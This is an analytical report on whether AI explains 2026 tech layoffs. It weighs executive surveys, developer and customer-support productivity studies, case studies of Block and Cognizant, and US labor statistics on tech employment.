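An executive who credited AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer employees would have an implied gain of 1.5%.

| Effect of AI | Survey | Already felt | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Yotzov and colleagues | +0.29% over three years | +1.4% over three years |
| Employment | Yotzov and colleagues | About zero | −0.7% over three years |
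| Productivity, direct estimate | Baslandze and colleagues | +1.8% in 2025 | +3.0% in 2026 |
| Productivity, implied | Baslandze and colleagues | +0.6% in 2025 | +1.8% in 2026 |
| Employment | Baslandze and colleagues | About zero in 2025 | −0.4% in 2026 |

In the four-country survey, 69% of firms were using AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. Executives expected much larger effects over the next few years, which fits the survey evidence that many companies cut staff in anticipation of AI.

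Baslandze and colleagues think the implied gain is smaller than the direct estimate because revenue takes time to catch up and does not yet reflect better quality. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them. The implied figure is also uncertain because it depends on the same executives' guesses about how much AI had changed revenue and employment.

The expected 0.4% fall in employment equals about 502,000 American jobs, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000. That is more than three times the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Both figures can be right, because a company can shrink without announcing layoffs. Yotzov and colleagues found that British executives who expected AI to reduce their staff thought that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

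These surveys are a poor test of RationalFX's tally. They describe typical firms, whereas most of the AI-linked cuts in the tally came from Oracle. The median company in Baslandze and colleagues' sample had 118 employees. The four-country survey also limits how much one company can affect the average, because executives chose among five answers and the researchers counted any effect above 5% as 7.5%. A company that had replaced 40% of its staff with AI would therefore enter the average as a 7.5% reduction.

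Still, the results make large-scale displacement look unusual even among technology companies. British information and communications firms reported a productivity gain of 0.8% over three years, the largest of any sector. Atlassian cut about 10% of its staff, Livspace 12% and Block about 40%. If AI had already taken over that much of their work, these companies were far ahead of their industry.

Finance chiefs rated making production more efficient as a stronger motive for investing in AI than reducing labor costs, at 2.9 versus 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Large firms gave labor costs more weight than small ones did, and were also more likely to report that AI had reduced their staff.

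### Surveys from the summer of 2026

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that 61% of service firms were using AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. But at the median service firm with AI, only 17% of workers used it. AI can't save much labor at a firm where five out of six workers don't use it, unless it runs a whole process by itself.

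Of the service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff. None of the manufacturers reported AI layoffs. These are shares of firms, so the 4% could include a company that laid off thousands of workers.

Firms in the region had expected more layoffs than this. In August 2025, 1% reported AI layoffs but 13% expected them in the coming months, according to *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025). HR Dive reported that the New York Fed was already wary of such forecasts, because about the same share of firms had expected layoffs in 2024 and very few had made them. The 4% figure suggests that firms overestimated again, though it would not include any layoffs in late 2025.

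Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) covered the technology industry directly. In late June 2026, the government agency questioned 289 high-tech companies with about 130,000 employees. It asked about hiring and layoffs before mentioning AI so that the subject would not influence the earlier answers.

| Share of companies | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave AI as a reason for broad layoffs already made | 5% | 7% |
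| Gave efficiency as a reason for those layoffs | 26% | 28% |
| Had reduced hiring because of AI | 3% | 10% |
| Among those planning layoffs: AI had some effect on the plans | 29% | 33% |
| Among those planning layoffs: AI had a significant effect | 0% | 17% |

The last two rows combined give the survey's most striking result: the share of companies whose layoff plans AI had affected rose from 29% to 50%. The agency calls that effect "substantial" in its summary, but its detailed results do not support the word, because two thirds of those companies reported only some effect in June. The share giving the stronger answer still rose notably, from zero to 17%, but the agency did not publish how many companies were planning layoffs, and the percentages would be unreliable if there were few.

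More Israeli companies reduced hiring because of AI than had planned to, the opposite of what happened with layoffs in New York. In December 2025, 5% planned to hire less over the next six months because of AI, and about 10% later reported doing so. The Israel Innovation Authority warns that the wording of the question and the group of respondents changed between the two surveys, so the comparison indicates only a trend.

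The layoff rate was 6.6% at software companies and 1.1% at hardware companies. The gap could be a sign that AI is replacing programmers, but the agency also points to competition. Even without taking over any of a company's own work, AI can hurt a software company by helping its rivals and help a chip company by increasing demand for chips.

### Studies of software developers

Executives see AI's effects from a distance. Studies of developers are closer to the work, and their results changed quickly between 2025 and 2026.

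METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran two trials in which it randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each programming task. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI had made them faster. This is a good reason to be cautious about productivity figures based on people's impressions.

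Unlike the first trial, the second, which began in August 2025, measured a speedup with AI. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time, and 47 new participants took 4% less. Both results could be due to chance, because the margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR thinks the true gains were larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also put some people off. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that newer models were causing "material acceleration", but it no longer considered this kind of trial reliable.

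The most relevant study is Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), because it covers the tech industry and includes the months of the layoff count. It followed engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two tools that carry out programming tasks with some independence. It counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team has accepted into its software.

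Engineers who were using the tools in the second week of January merged 24% more pull requests through April 29 than the researchers estimated they would have without them, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers based this estimate on the output of engineers who never used either tool, which had followed a similar pattern before the rollout. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, which is not a clear decline. It was in addition to any gains from older AI tools, which Microsoft had offered for years.

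If merged pull requests measured output perfectly and every engineer gained equally, a 24% gain would let a company maintain its output with 19% fewer engineers. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them, which would correspond to 33% fewer engineers. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not treat the 50% as an effect of the tools, because engineers may use them most in weeks when they have work that suits the tools.

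These results support the displacement view better than the surveys do. They show that by March 2026 coding agents could raise productivity enough to make a 10% cut in engineers plausible. But that gain is far too small to justify WiseTech's plan to cut up to half its product development staff, or Block's cut of about 40% of the whole company.

The study has weaknesses that could make the gain look larger than it was. The engineers chose to use the tools, and the researchers included only people who already merged code regularly. A test with a false start date in October 2025 found no effect, which makes it less likely that these engineers' output was already growing faster than that of other engineers. A merged pull request can also be small or badly written. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their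 interpretation.

Earlier trials found a similar average gain, but it was distributed differently among developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that AI raised productivity by 26% in a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their software well gained little or nothing. At Microsoft in 2026, mid-level engineers who used the agents three days a week merged about 21% more, though the most junior engineers gained even more.

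More code does not necessarily mean more working software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the software analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. A company that has laid off developers has fewer people to find and fix those faults.

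The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to how many engineers a company needs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Engineers still approved all of it, and they have to decide what to build and find out why software fails.

### Studies of customer support

The best-known study of support staff is *Generative AI at Work*, which covered 5,172 agents who gained access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, so the same number of issues would take 13% fewer hours. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

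That result comes from a tool that predates ChatGPT. The company introduced the assistant between November 2020 and February 2021, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

A randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents with under a year's experience over four weeks in January and February 2024. About half had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Those agents identified the problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. At that rate, 99 people could handle the chats of a team of 100.

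The saving shrank because identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat. Agents spent much of the rest waiting for sellers or other departments to approve a solution. They also used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Customers gave slightly better ratings but returned with the same problem just as often, and the best agents' service got worse.

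Neither study measured what happens when AI handles a case alone. At Alibaba, customers reached human agents only after a chatbot had failed to help them, so the trial left out any work the chatbot had already taken over from people. Newer systems that resolve whole cases could save far more labor than an assistant that drafts a few lines. The two studies are good evidence of how savings on a single task shrink, but they are weak evidence of what AI could do in support departments by 2026.

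### From hours saved to jobs removed

The same arithmetic applies to any team whose members do several kinds of work:

share of hours freed = share of work AI helps with × time saved on that work

If ten developers each work 40 hours a week and spend 40% of that time writing code, the team spends 160 of its 400 hours on code. If AI reduces that coding time by 20%, the team saves 32 hours, which is 8% of its working time and less than one full-time job. The savings are spread over ten people, so each gains about three hours. If the team then spends 12 extra hours a week reviewing code that AI wrote, the savings fall to 20 hours, or 5%.

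To free 40% of this team's hours, roughly the proportion of staff that Block cut, AI would have to do all of the coding unsupervised or halve the time needed for 80% of the team's work. Even the gain that Ahuja reported for Block's engineers falls short of that.

A company that saves 8% of the working hours of 10,000 developers saves the equivalent of 800 full-time jobs, and it could merge teams until it needed 800 fewer people. The remaining developers would have to take over their former colleagues' meetings, design work and support duties as well as their code. Savings on this scale may partly explain why large firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues were more likely than small ones to expect AI to reduce their staff.

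Companies can also use the time AI saves to do more. Developers at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that they were making changes they would never have attempted before, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Some of the additional pull requests were therefore work that no one would have done without AI, and a company that dismissed the developers would give up that work.

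When companies do use the time AI saves to reduce staff, hiring less is often easier than laying people off. A team with 8% of its time free can leave a position empty when someone resigns, without deciding whose job AI has replaced. *Vibe Coding* reports that the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify requires teams to show why AI cannot do a job before they ask for more staff. In New York and Israel, more companies reported hiring less because of AI than laying people off because of it. RationalFX counts only layoffs, so its tally leaves out these reductions.

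### Hodjat's forecast

In early April 2026, Cognizant's Babak Hodjat forecast that real productivity gains were six months to a year away, or between October 2026 and April 2027. That period had not ended by early December. He did not say how large the gains would be, and Tom's Hardware also reported that he expected the full impact to take more than a year.

Hodjat's forecast was too cautious about programming. Microsoft's engineers were already merging more code in January, and by February METR had evidence of faster work. When Hodjat spoke, these findings had either just appeared or were known only to the companies and researchers involved.

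AI models improved a great deal during 2026. By December, the best ones could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trials from 2024 and 2025 understate what companies could do with AI by the end of the year. The surveys of executives are out of date for the same reason. But even with better models, a company still has to give employees access, reorganize its work and check the results. In August, most workers at the typical New York service firm with AI were not using it.

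The forecast remains unproven for whole companies. The New York and Israeli surveys took place before October and covered staffing, not output. Jatin Dalal, chief financial officer of Hodjat's employer, Cognizant, forecast that a restructuring called Project Leap would save $200 million to $300 million in 2026, according to CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs* (2026). That is $560 to $840 for each of its 357,000 employees. These savings would not show that productivity had risen, because the plan includes hiring more graduates and having fewer layers above them, which would lower the average salary anyway.

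Repeating the surveys of executives will provide a better test. Yotzov and colleagues plan to run theirs twice a year from 2026, and the results can be compared with the finance chiefs' forecast of a 1.8% implied gain for 2026. If Hodjat was right about the timing, most companies that cut staff in the first quarter did so in anticipation, before AI had made up for the lost labor, even if it later did.

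## What the companies did afterwards

The three explanations for the layoffs lead to different predictions about what a company does next. The table splits the third in two, because a company that needs cash may behave differently from one that is waiting for better AI.

| Explanation | Staff | Output and service | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI had taken over the work | Stays down | Holds up or grows | No clear prediction |
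| AI was an excuse | The company rehires, moves the work abroad, or stays small because demand is weak | Falls if demand is weak, holds up if the staff were surplus | No clear prediction |
| The company wanted money for AI | Stays down | May suffer | Keeps rising |
| Managers expected AI to do the work later | Stays down only if the AI works | May suffer until it does | Continues |

If a company stays small after layoffs while its sales grow, AI may be doing the work of the people it laid off, or the company may have hired too many people in the first place. Rehiring people for the same work would be evidence against AI displacement, but hiring for other roles would not, because a company whose AI writes code may still need more salespeople.

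Some of the predictions are hard to test so soon. WiseTech's cuts run to the end of its 2027 fiscal year. Telstra said from the start that some work would go to Infosys and to India, so new jobs at Infosys or in India would only confirm what it had said. By July, TradingPlatforms had recorded about 1,100 Amazon layoffs beyond January's 16,000, so there had been no third round of similar size.

Meta's decision to call off its November layoffs is weak evidence against the claim that AI was replacing workers, since Project OT was based on the assumption that AI would let teams keep shrinking. Employee anger could also explain the decision. Meta's rising capital spending fits the financial explanation.

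Block and Cognizant are more revealing because Block attributed its layoffs to AI more strongly than almost any other company did, and Cognizant announced a restructuring only weeks after its AI chief said he did not expect layoffs there.

### Block's results after the cut

Block's business kept growing after it cut about 40% of its staff. Its gross profit was 27% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% higher in the third. In February it forecast a gross profit of $12.2 billion for the year. By November it expected $12.63 billion, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). With 6,000 employees, that would be $2.1 million each, slightly more than Ahuja had predicted.

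These results rule out weak demand as the reason Block stayed small. They are weaker evidence that AI replaced 4,000 people, because much of the growth came from lending, which needs few extra workers. Consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), which credited the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Cash App's monthly users grew only 4%, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

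Lending also brings losses when customers don't repay. The table shows roughly how Block's adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and some other charges, rose from $480 million to $923 million. The figure for other costs is what remains after the two items above it.

| Change from the third quarter of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | Up about $580 million |
| Losses on transactions and loans | Up about $240 million |
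| All other adjusted costs | Down about $100 million |
| Adjusted operating income | Up about $440 million |

Most of the improvement therefore came from higher gross profit rather than lower costs. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, Block expected the February layoffs to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. But its other costs fell by only about half that much, so Block was probably spending much of the savings elsewhere.

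In August, analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Block's adjusted operating expenses to rise slightly, from $4.48 billion in the first half of the year to $4.56 billion in the second, although they estimated that the layoffs alone could have lowered quarterly expenses by around 18%. Block said it was investing in sales, Cash App products and AI infrastructure, according to *Block’s spending rise despite 40% workforce cut leaves analysts weighing growth prospects* (2026), an article in The Block, a cryptocurrency news site unrelated to the company.

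Mizuho's estimate accounts for part of the puzzle. An 18% reduction would be about $400 million a quarter, nearly twice what Block expected to save. Still, Block was moving some money from payroll to AI, as the financial explanation predicts, even though Dorsey had justified the cuts by pointing to what a smaller team could do.

Spending on product development fell 11% from a year earlier to $636 million in the third quarter, 商傳媒 reported. The Taiwanese news service took lower spending and higher gross profit together as a sign that AI was doing the work of staff who had left. That doesn't follow, because this year's profit may come from products that a larger team built last year.

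### Whether Block's engineers kept up

Block reported in its May shareholder letter (*Form 8-K*, 2026) that production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. For example, if 100 engineers made 100 changes a week in January and 40 of them then lost their jobs, the remaining 60 would make 150 changes a week at 2.5 times the January rate, 50% more than the full team had made.

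That is far above the 24% gain at Microsoft, but Block had no comparison group. It compared its engineers before and after a mass layoff, so the average would have risen even without AI if the company dismissed the people who changed the least code. Builderbot, an AI tool developed at Block, was also making 15% of the changes almost by itself. Leaving those out would lower the increase to a little over twofold, assuming Block counted them and Builderbot made none in January.

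Block reported that its rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40% lower in the first quarter than in the previous one, although early cuts should have hurt reliability. Most of that quarter came before the layoffs, but Block wrote that the rate kept improving in the two months after them. Smaller code changes could also lower the rate, because less can go wrong in each one.

In August, Dorsey was still making the same case, saying that AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). These are a chief executive's claims about his own decision, but they are specific enough to make it unlikely that software development at Block stalled, and they are better evidence than its profits that AI displaced engineers there.

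### Rehiring and new cuts at Block

By March 19, Block had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it dismissed, including one who said that Block's leadership had blamed the layoff on "a clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). That is about 0.1%, whereas Forrester had forecast that companies would quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. However, the count came only three weeks after the announcement and would not have included offshore hiring.

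Block did add people in other roles, expanding its field sales team in the United States and abroad in the first quarter. Ahuja had also said that the company would spend on "senior AI engineering talent", the trade publication Banking Dive reported. AI could still have displaced the programmers Block cut, even though the company hired salespeople afterwards.

Gross profit at Square, Block's business serving merchants, grew 9% in the first quarter and 14% in the third. In the second quarter, Square's American payment volume grew at its fastest rate since early 2023, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Block credited growth in new merchant business partly to investment in field sales, so some of the improvement came from people rather than AI.

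On November 4, the day after it published its third-quarter results, Block began cutting jobs again. Baller Alert, an entertainment site relaying a Business Insider report, said the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block did not disclose how many people lost their jobs. Its notice to employees mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI.

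The new cuts went against Dorsey's argument in February that one large reduction was better than repeated rounds, which he called destructive to morale and trust. They also affected an area Block had meant to protect. Ahuja told Fortune (2026) that managers had planned the first layoffs around keeping the platforms reliable, preserving compliance and risk work, and delivering new products.

If AI had become good enough by November to answer more customers and handle more routine risk checks, then it displaced workers in the second round. Block's loan losses were also rising, which gave it a reason to save money apart from AI. The wording of the notice fits displacement somewhat better, but "better tools" could mean almost any software.

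### How many jobs Cognizant cut

Cognizant announced Project Leap on April 29 but did not say how many jobs it would cut. In its first-quarter results, the company budgeted $200 million to $270 million for severance and other personnel costs, plus $30 million to $50 million for other charges (Cognizant, 2026).

Two Indian news organizations turned that plan into very different numbers. Mint reported that Cognizant would cut roughly 1% of its workforce, or more than 4,000 jobs, according to Business Today's *Cognizant to cut over 4,000 jobs* (2026). Moneycontrol estimated 12,000 to 15,000. Outlook Business' *Cognizant Plans to Cut Up to 15,000 Jobs* explains that Moneycontrol worked backwards from the severance budget:

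1. It assumed that an employee in India earned 1.5 million rupees a year and would receive six months' pay, or 750,000 rupees (roughly $8,000).
2. It assumed that an employee in a higher-cost country such as the United States earned about $100,000 and would receive $50,000.
3. It divided the budget between the two groups, with 12,000 to 13,000 of the cuts in India.

The number of people the budget would cover depends almost entirely on how much of it is spent in India. It would cover 4,000 to 5,400 people if Cognizant spent it all on American employees, and 25,000 or more if it spent it all in India. Mint's figure of 4,000 implies $50,000 to $67,500 per person, which would be plausible if most of the cuts were in expensive countries but not if most were in India, where more than 250,000 of Cognizant's employees work.

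TradingPlatforms treated 15,000, the top of Moneycontrol's range for job cuts at Cognizant, as a count. Using Mint's figure of 4,000 would lower the AI share of TradingPlatforms' July tally from 56.2% to 52.9%. On November 11, more than six months after Cognizant announced the program, Gupta (2026) still wrote in *IT layoffs* that the company "may cut" 15,000 jobs.

Cognizant's headcount doesn't settle the dispute over how many layoffs AI caused. The figures below come from its first-quarter results and from the second-quarter results it published in July (Cognizant, 2026).

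| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 343,800 |
| December 31, 2025 | 351,600 |
| March 31, 2026 | 357,600 |
| June 30, 2026 | 356,700 |

Cognizant's headcount fell by only 900 in the quarter when Project Leap began, and it was still 12,900 higher than a year earlier. But on June 22 the company completed its purchase of Astreya, an IT services company. If Cognizant included Astreya's employees in its June headcount, the rest of its workforce shrank by more than 900.

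The end of June was also early to judge the program's effects. Chief executive Ravi Kumar S had said the program would take a "couple of months" and its effects would last another three to four, CRN reported. The cuts did reach beyond India. The Irish Times' *Cognizant cuts Irish workforce a year after Cork expansion plan* (2026) reported job cuts in Ireland at the start of July.

Even a later headcount would be hard to interpret. About 13% of the employees in Cognizant's technology services business resign each year. At that rate across the whole company, about 46,000 people would leave annually, so Cognizant could shrink by 15,000 in about four months without dismissing anyone. If it laid off 15,000 people and replaced them with graduates, its headcount would not change.

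### Why Cognizant cut staff, and whom it hired

Cognizant's stated reasons fit more than one explanation. It said that Project Leap would fund investments in AI and other services, retrain employees, produce a "properly sized" workforce and make operations more productive "through AI-led efficiencies". Funding investments is the financial explanation. "AI-led efficiencies" could mean that AI was already doing some of the work or that managers expected it to.

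Kumar mainly described a change in the mix of staff. IT services companies have traditionally worked as a pyramid, with a few senior people supervising many juniors. Kumar wanted a broader, shorter pyramid, with more graduates at the bottom and fewer layers above them. Cognizant had hired around 20,000 people in 2025, and he expected to hire more in 2026. In September the company announced another 1,500 graduate jobs, according to *Cognizant AI research puts $4.5tn on US job exposure* (Stan, 2026).

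Cognizant was expanding its junior staff, which most forecasts of AI displacement would not predict. The research firm Bernstein thought that IT companies were moving toward a diamond-shaped workforce, with few juniors, as AI took over coding, test documentation and basic support, CRN reported. Cognizant's approach suggests either that it still needed people for routine work or that graduates with AI tools could replace more expensive colleagues.

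In the second case, experienced employees would still have lost their jobs because of AI, but Cognizant's total headcount would not show it. Graduates also cost less, so the company had a reason to make the same change without AI. Its plans are consistent with each of these possibilities.

Cognizant's results up to June show little sign that AI let it do more work with fewer people. Second-quarter revenue rose 4.5% from a year earlier and headcount rose 3.8%, so revenue per employee grew by less than 1%. Kumar had said in April that nearly 40% of the company's code was AI-assisted. Revenue can understate a productivity gain if customers demand lower prices for work that AI has made easier, and Bernstein thought AI was putting downward pressure on prices in IT services.

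The financial explanation has some support. Cognizant planned to put a third of the savings into training its staff and two thirds into AI, partnerships and its other services, according to CRN. Only a little of the savings would reach this year's profit. The company raised its forecast for adjusted operating margin by 0.1 percentage points, worth about $22 million on its expected revenue, compared with expected savings of $200 million to $300 million.

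But Cognizant could have funded the investments without cutting jobs. In the first half of 2026, it spent $1.6 billion buying back its own shares, more than five times the most it expected to save from Project Leap that year.

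## Whether job statistics show tech workers being displaced

Official job statistics cover every employer, so unlike a single company's headcount, they include people who lost one job and found another. US figures show unusually high layoffs in part of the tech industry in early 2026, followed by a modest loss of jobs, while unemployment among people in tech occupations stayed low. This pattern looks more like workers moving between employers than AI taking over their work on a large scale, though it could still hide a shortage of jobs for people starting their careers.

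### The tally next to ordinary job turnover

American employers laid off or fired about 1.9 million people in March 2026, or 61,000 a day. RationalFX counted 78,557 tech layoffs worldwide over three months, about a day and a quarter's worth at that rate. American companies made 59,510 of those cuts, an average of 19,800 a month. That is about 1% of all American layoffs and firings in March, although some of the workers cut lived abroad.

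The official figure comes from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), "layoffs and discharges" include downsizing, firings for poor performance or misconduct, and the end of seasonal jobs. A restaurant that lets two waiters go after the summer adds two to the total, but issues no press release and files no WARN notice, so layoff trackers miss them. Most job losses are like these, which is the main reason announced cuts are a small part of the total. Comparing RationalFX's tally with the official figure also makes the tally look smaller than it should, since RationalFX was not trying to count firings or the end of seasonal jobs.

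James and Pendell note that employers hired 5.5 million people in March, almost three times as many as they laid off.

The tally is also small next to the tech workforce. CompTIA, which sells IT training and certifications, estimates that American tech companies employ 5.3 million people in all kinds of jobs, according to Georgia CEO's *Latest Employment Data Reflects Drag on Tech Hiring* (2026). The 59,510 cuts equal 1.1% of that number, or about 0.9% without the 10,100 Oracle layoffs that probably happened in India. Indeed Hiring Lab put the monthly layoff rate for the whole economy at 1.2% in March, which would mean about 64,000 layoffs in an industry with 5.3 million workers.

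National job totals are too imprecise to confirm or refute RationalFX's AI count. Payroll employment has to change by about 122,000 in a month to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and that is more than three times the 37,638 AI-linked cuts. A steady national job market is therefore not evidence that those cuts had other causes. Figures for individual industries are more useful.

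### Employment in tech industries

The table shows the number of jobs in the information sector and three comparison groups, from the same Bureau of Labor Statistics release.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
| Web search portals and other information services | 183,700 | 184,300 | +0.3% |
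| Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −5.9% |
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −5.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | −4.4% |
| **Information sector, total** | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 369,500 | 376,800 | +2.0% |
| All nonfarm jobs | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |

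The information sector lost 119,000 jobs in a year, but it is a poor measure of tech employment because telecommunications, film and broadcasting account for 59% of the loss. The four industries closest to software are the first three in the table and computer systems design, which includes companies that write software for clients. Together they lost about 74,000 jobs, or 1.9%, while employment in the whole economy grew slightly.

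Some of that loss may result only from how the bureau classifies jobs. It assigns each workplace to an industry by the workplace's main activity, so a job at an Amazon warehouse counts as transportation and warehousing. If a software company moves its developers to an office that mainly does consulting, the information sector shrinks even though nobody has lost a job. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that many information workers moved to workplaces in other categories and did similar work there. The latest part of the sector's decline has taken employment back to its 2015 level. The site blames AI for that part but offers no test to separate AI from other causes.

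The timing of job losses in the official statistics does not closely match the layoff tally. Computer systems design had 2,369,600 jobs in March and 2,369,200 in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026), then lost about 15,000 by October. The information sector had been losing roughly 9,600 jobs a month since October 2025, then lost 21,000 in August and 11,000 in September. The decline almost stopped after that, as the sector lost 1,000 jobs in October and gained 1,000 in November.

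Layoffs can take a few months to appear in payroll statistics because people on paid leave still count as employed. Many of the Americans Oracle laid off in March could therefore have stayed in those statistics until June. Oracle's workers in India never appear in them.

### Layoffs, unemployment and job postings

The strongest sign of trouble is the layoff rate, the share of workers employers lay off or fire in a month. In the information sector it was 2.5% in January and 2.0% in February, compared with a long-term average of 1.18%, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab reported that it was 2.4% in March, up from 1.3% a year earlier.

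Those three rates add up to 6.9%, or about 190,000 people in a sector of roughly 2.8 million. Average rates would have produced about 99,000. The sum is rough because only the March rate is seasonally adjusted. Still, the excess of some 90,000 is larger than RationalFX's total for all American tech companies. This suggests that trackers missed many layoffs, although film, telecommunications and broadcasting probably account for part of the excess.

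A single month's layoff rate is unreliable evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* shows that the sector's rate rose by half a percentage point in March, less than the 0.7 points needed for statistical significance. Three months well above average are more convincing. Gallup's survey also suggests that tech workers are being displaced. James and Pendell found that they made up 13% of people who were unemployed because of a layoff but only 6% of people with jobs.

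The wave had largely passed by summer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 2.5% of information-sector workers left their jobs in July for any reason, including layoffs, resignations and retirements, barely more than the share laid off in March. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the layoff rate across the economy was 1% in October, near its historic low.

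Tech unemployment was above average when measured by industry but below average when measured by occupation. In October, 6.4% of people whose last job was in the information sector were unemployed, compared with 3.9% of all workers before seasonal adjustment. In tech occupations, the rate was 2.8% in July, according to CompTIA figures in CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The official rate for all workers that month was 4.1%.

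The two rates cover different people: a film editor counts only in the first, and a developer at a bank only in the second. If a software company lays off a developer and a bank hires them, unemployment in tech occupations does not change. It is also unclear whether the 6.4% was an increase, because the government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting household data in October 2025.

The low unemployment rate for tech occupations leaves out people who have never held a tech job. Statisticians assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never worked is missing from the rate. One who takes a job in a café counts as an employed food service worker.

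Demand for tech workers rose during the year, mostly outside tech companies:

- **July.** Employers had about 603,000 active tech postings. Software developers led with 46,082, CBINEWS reported. But employment in tech occupations fell by about 26,000 that month.
- **August.** Employment in tech occupations grew even though tech companies cut staff, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026).
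- **September.** Employer demand for tech workers reached a three-year high, CompTIA (2026) reported.
- **November.** Hiring activity was running well ahead of the previous year, according to CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026).

CompTIA earns money from people who want tech careers, so it has a reason to emphasize good news. But the official data fit its account of demand shifting to other industries. Job openings in the information sector fell 39%, from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 a year later, while openings in the whole economy rose slightly. In October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Irwin pointed out that these fields seem especially vulnerable to AI.

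Employers do not fill every opening, however, and the national hiring rate stayed at 3.4% that month. Employment in financial activities was also 103,000 lower in November than a year earlier, according to Wolf Street. Still, the October openings show that employers wanted people for white-collar work, which suggests that AI had not taken over most of it. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that job figures showed no sign of mass replacement by AI.

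### Comparing jobs that AI can and can't do

Industry figures cannot isolate AI's effect, because they also reflect everything else that happened to software companies. Economists therefore compare occupations. They give each one an exposure score based on how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Software developers score high and roofers score low. They then look at how employment changed in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

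estimated AI effect = change in more exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. A high score means only that AI could do much of the work, whether or not any employer uses it that way.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University analyzed in 2025. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By July 2025, employment among software developers of that age had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak. Employment among older workers in exposed jobs held steady or rose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of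 research on advanced AI.

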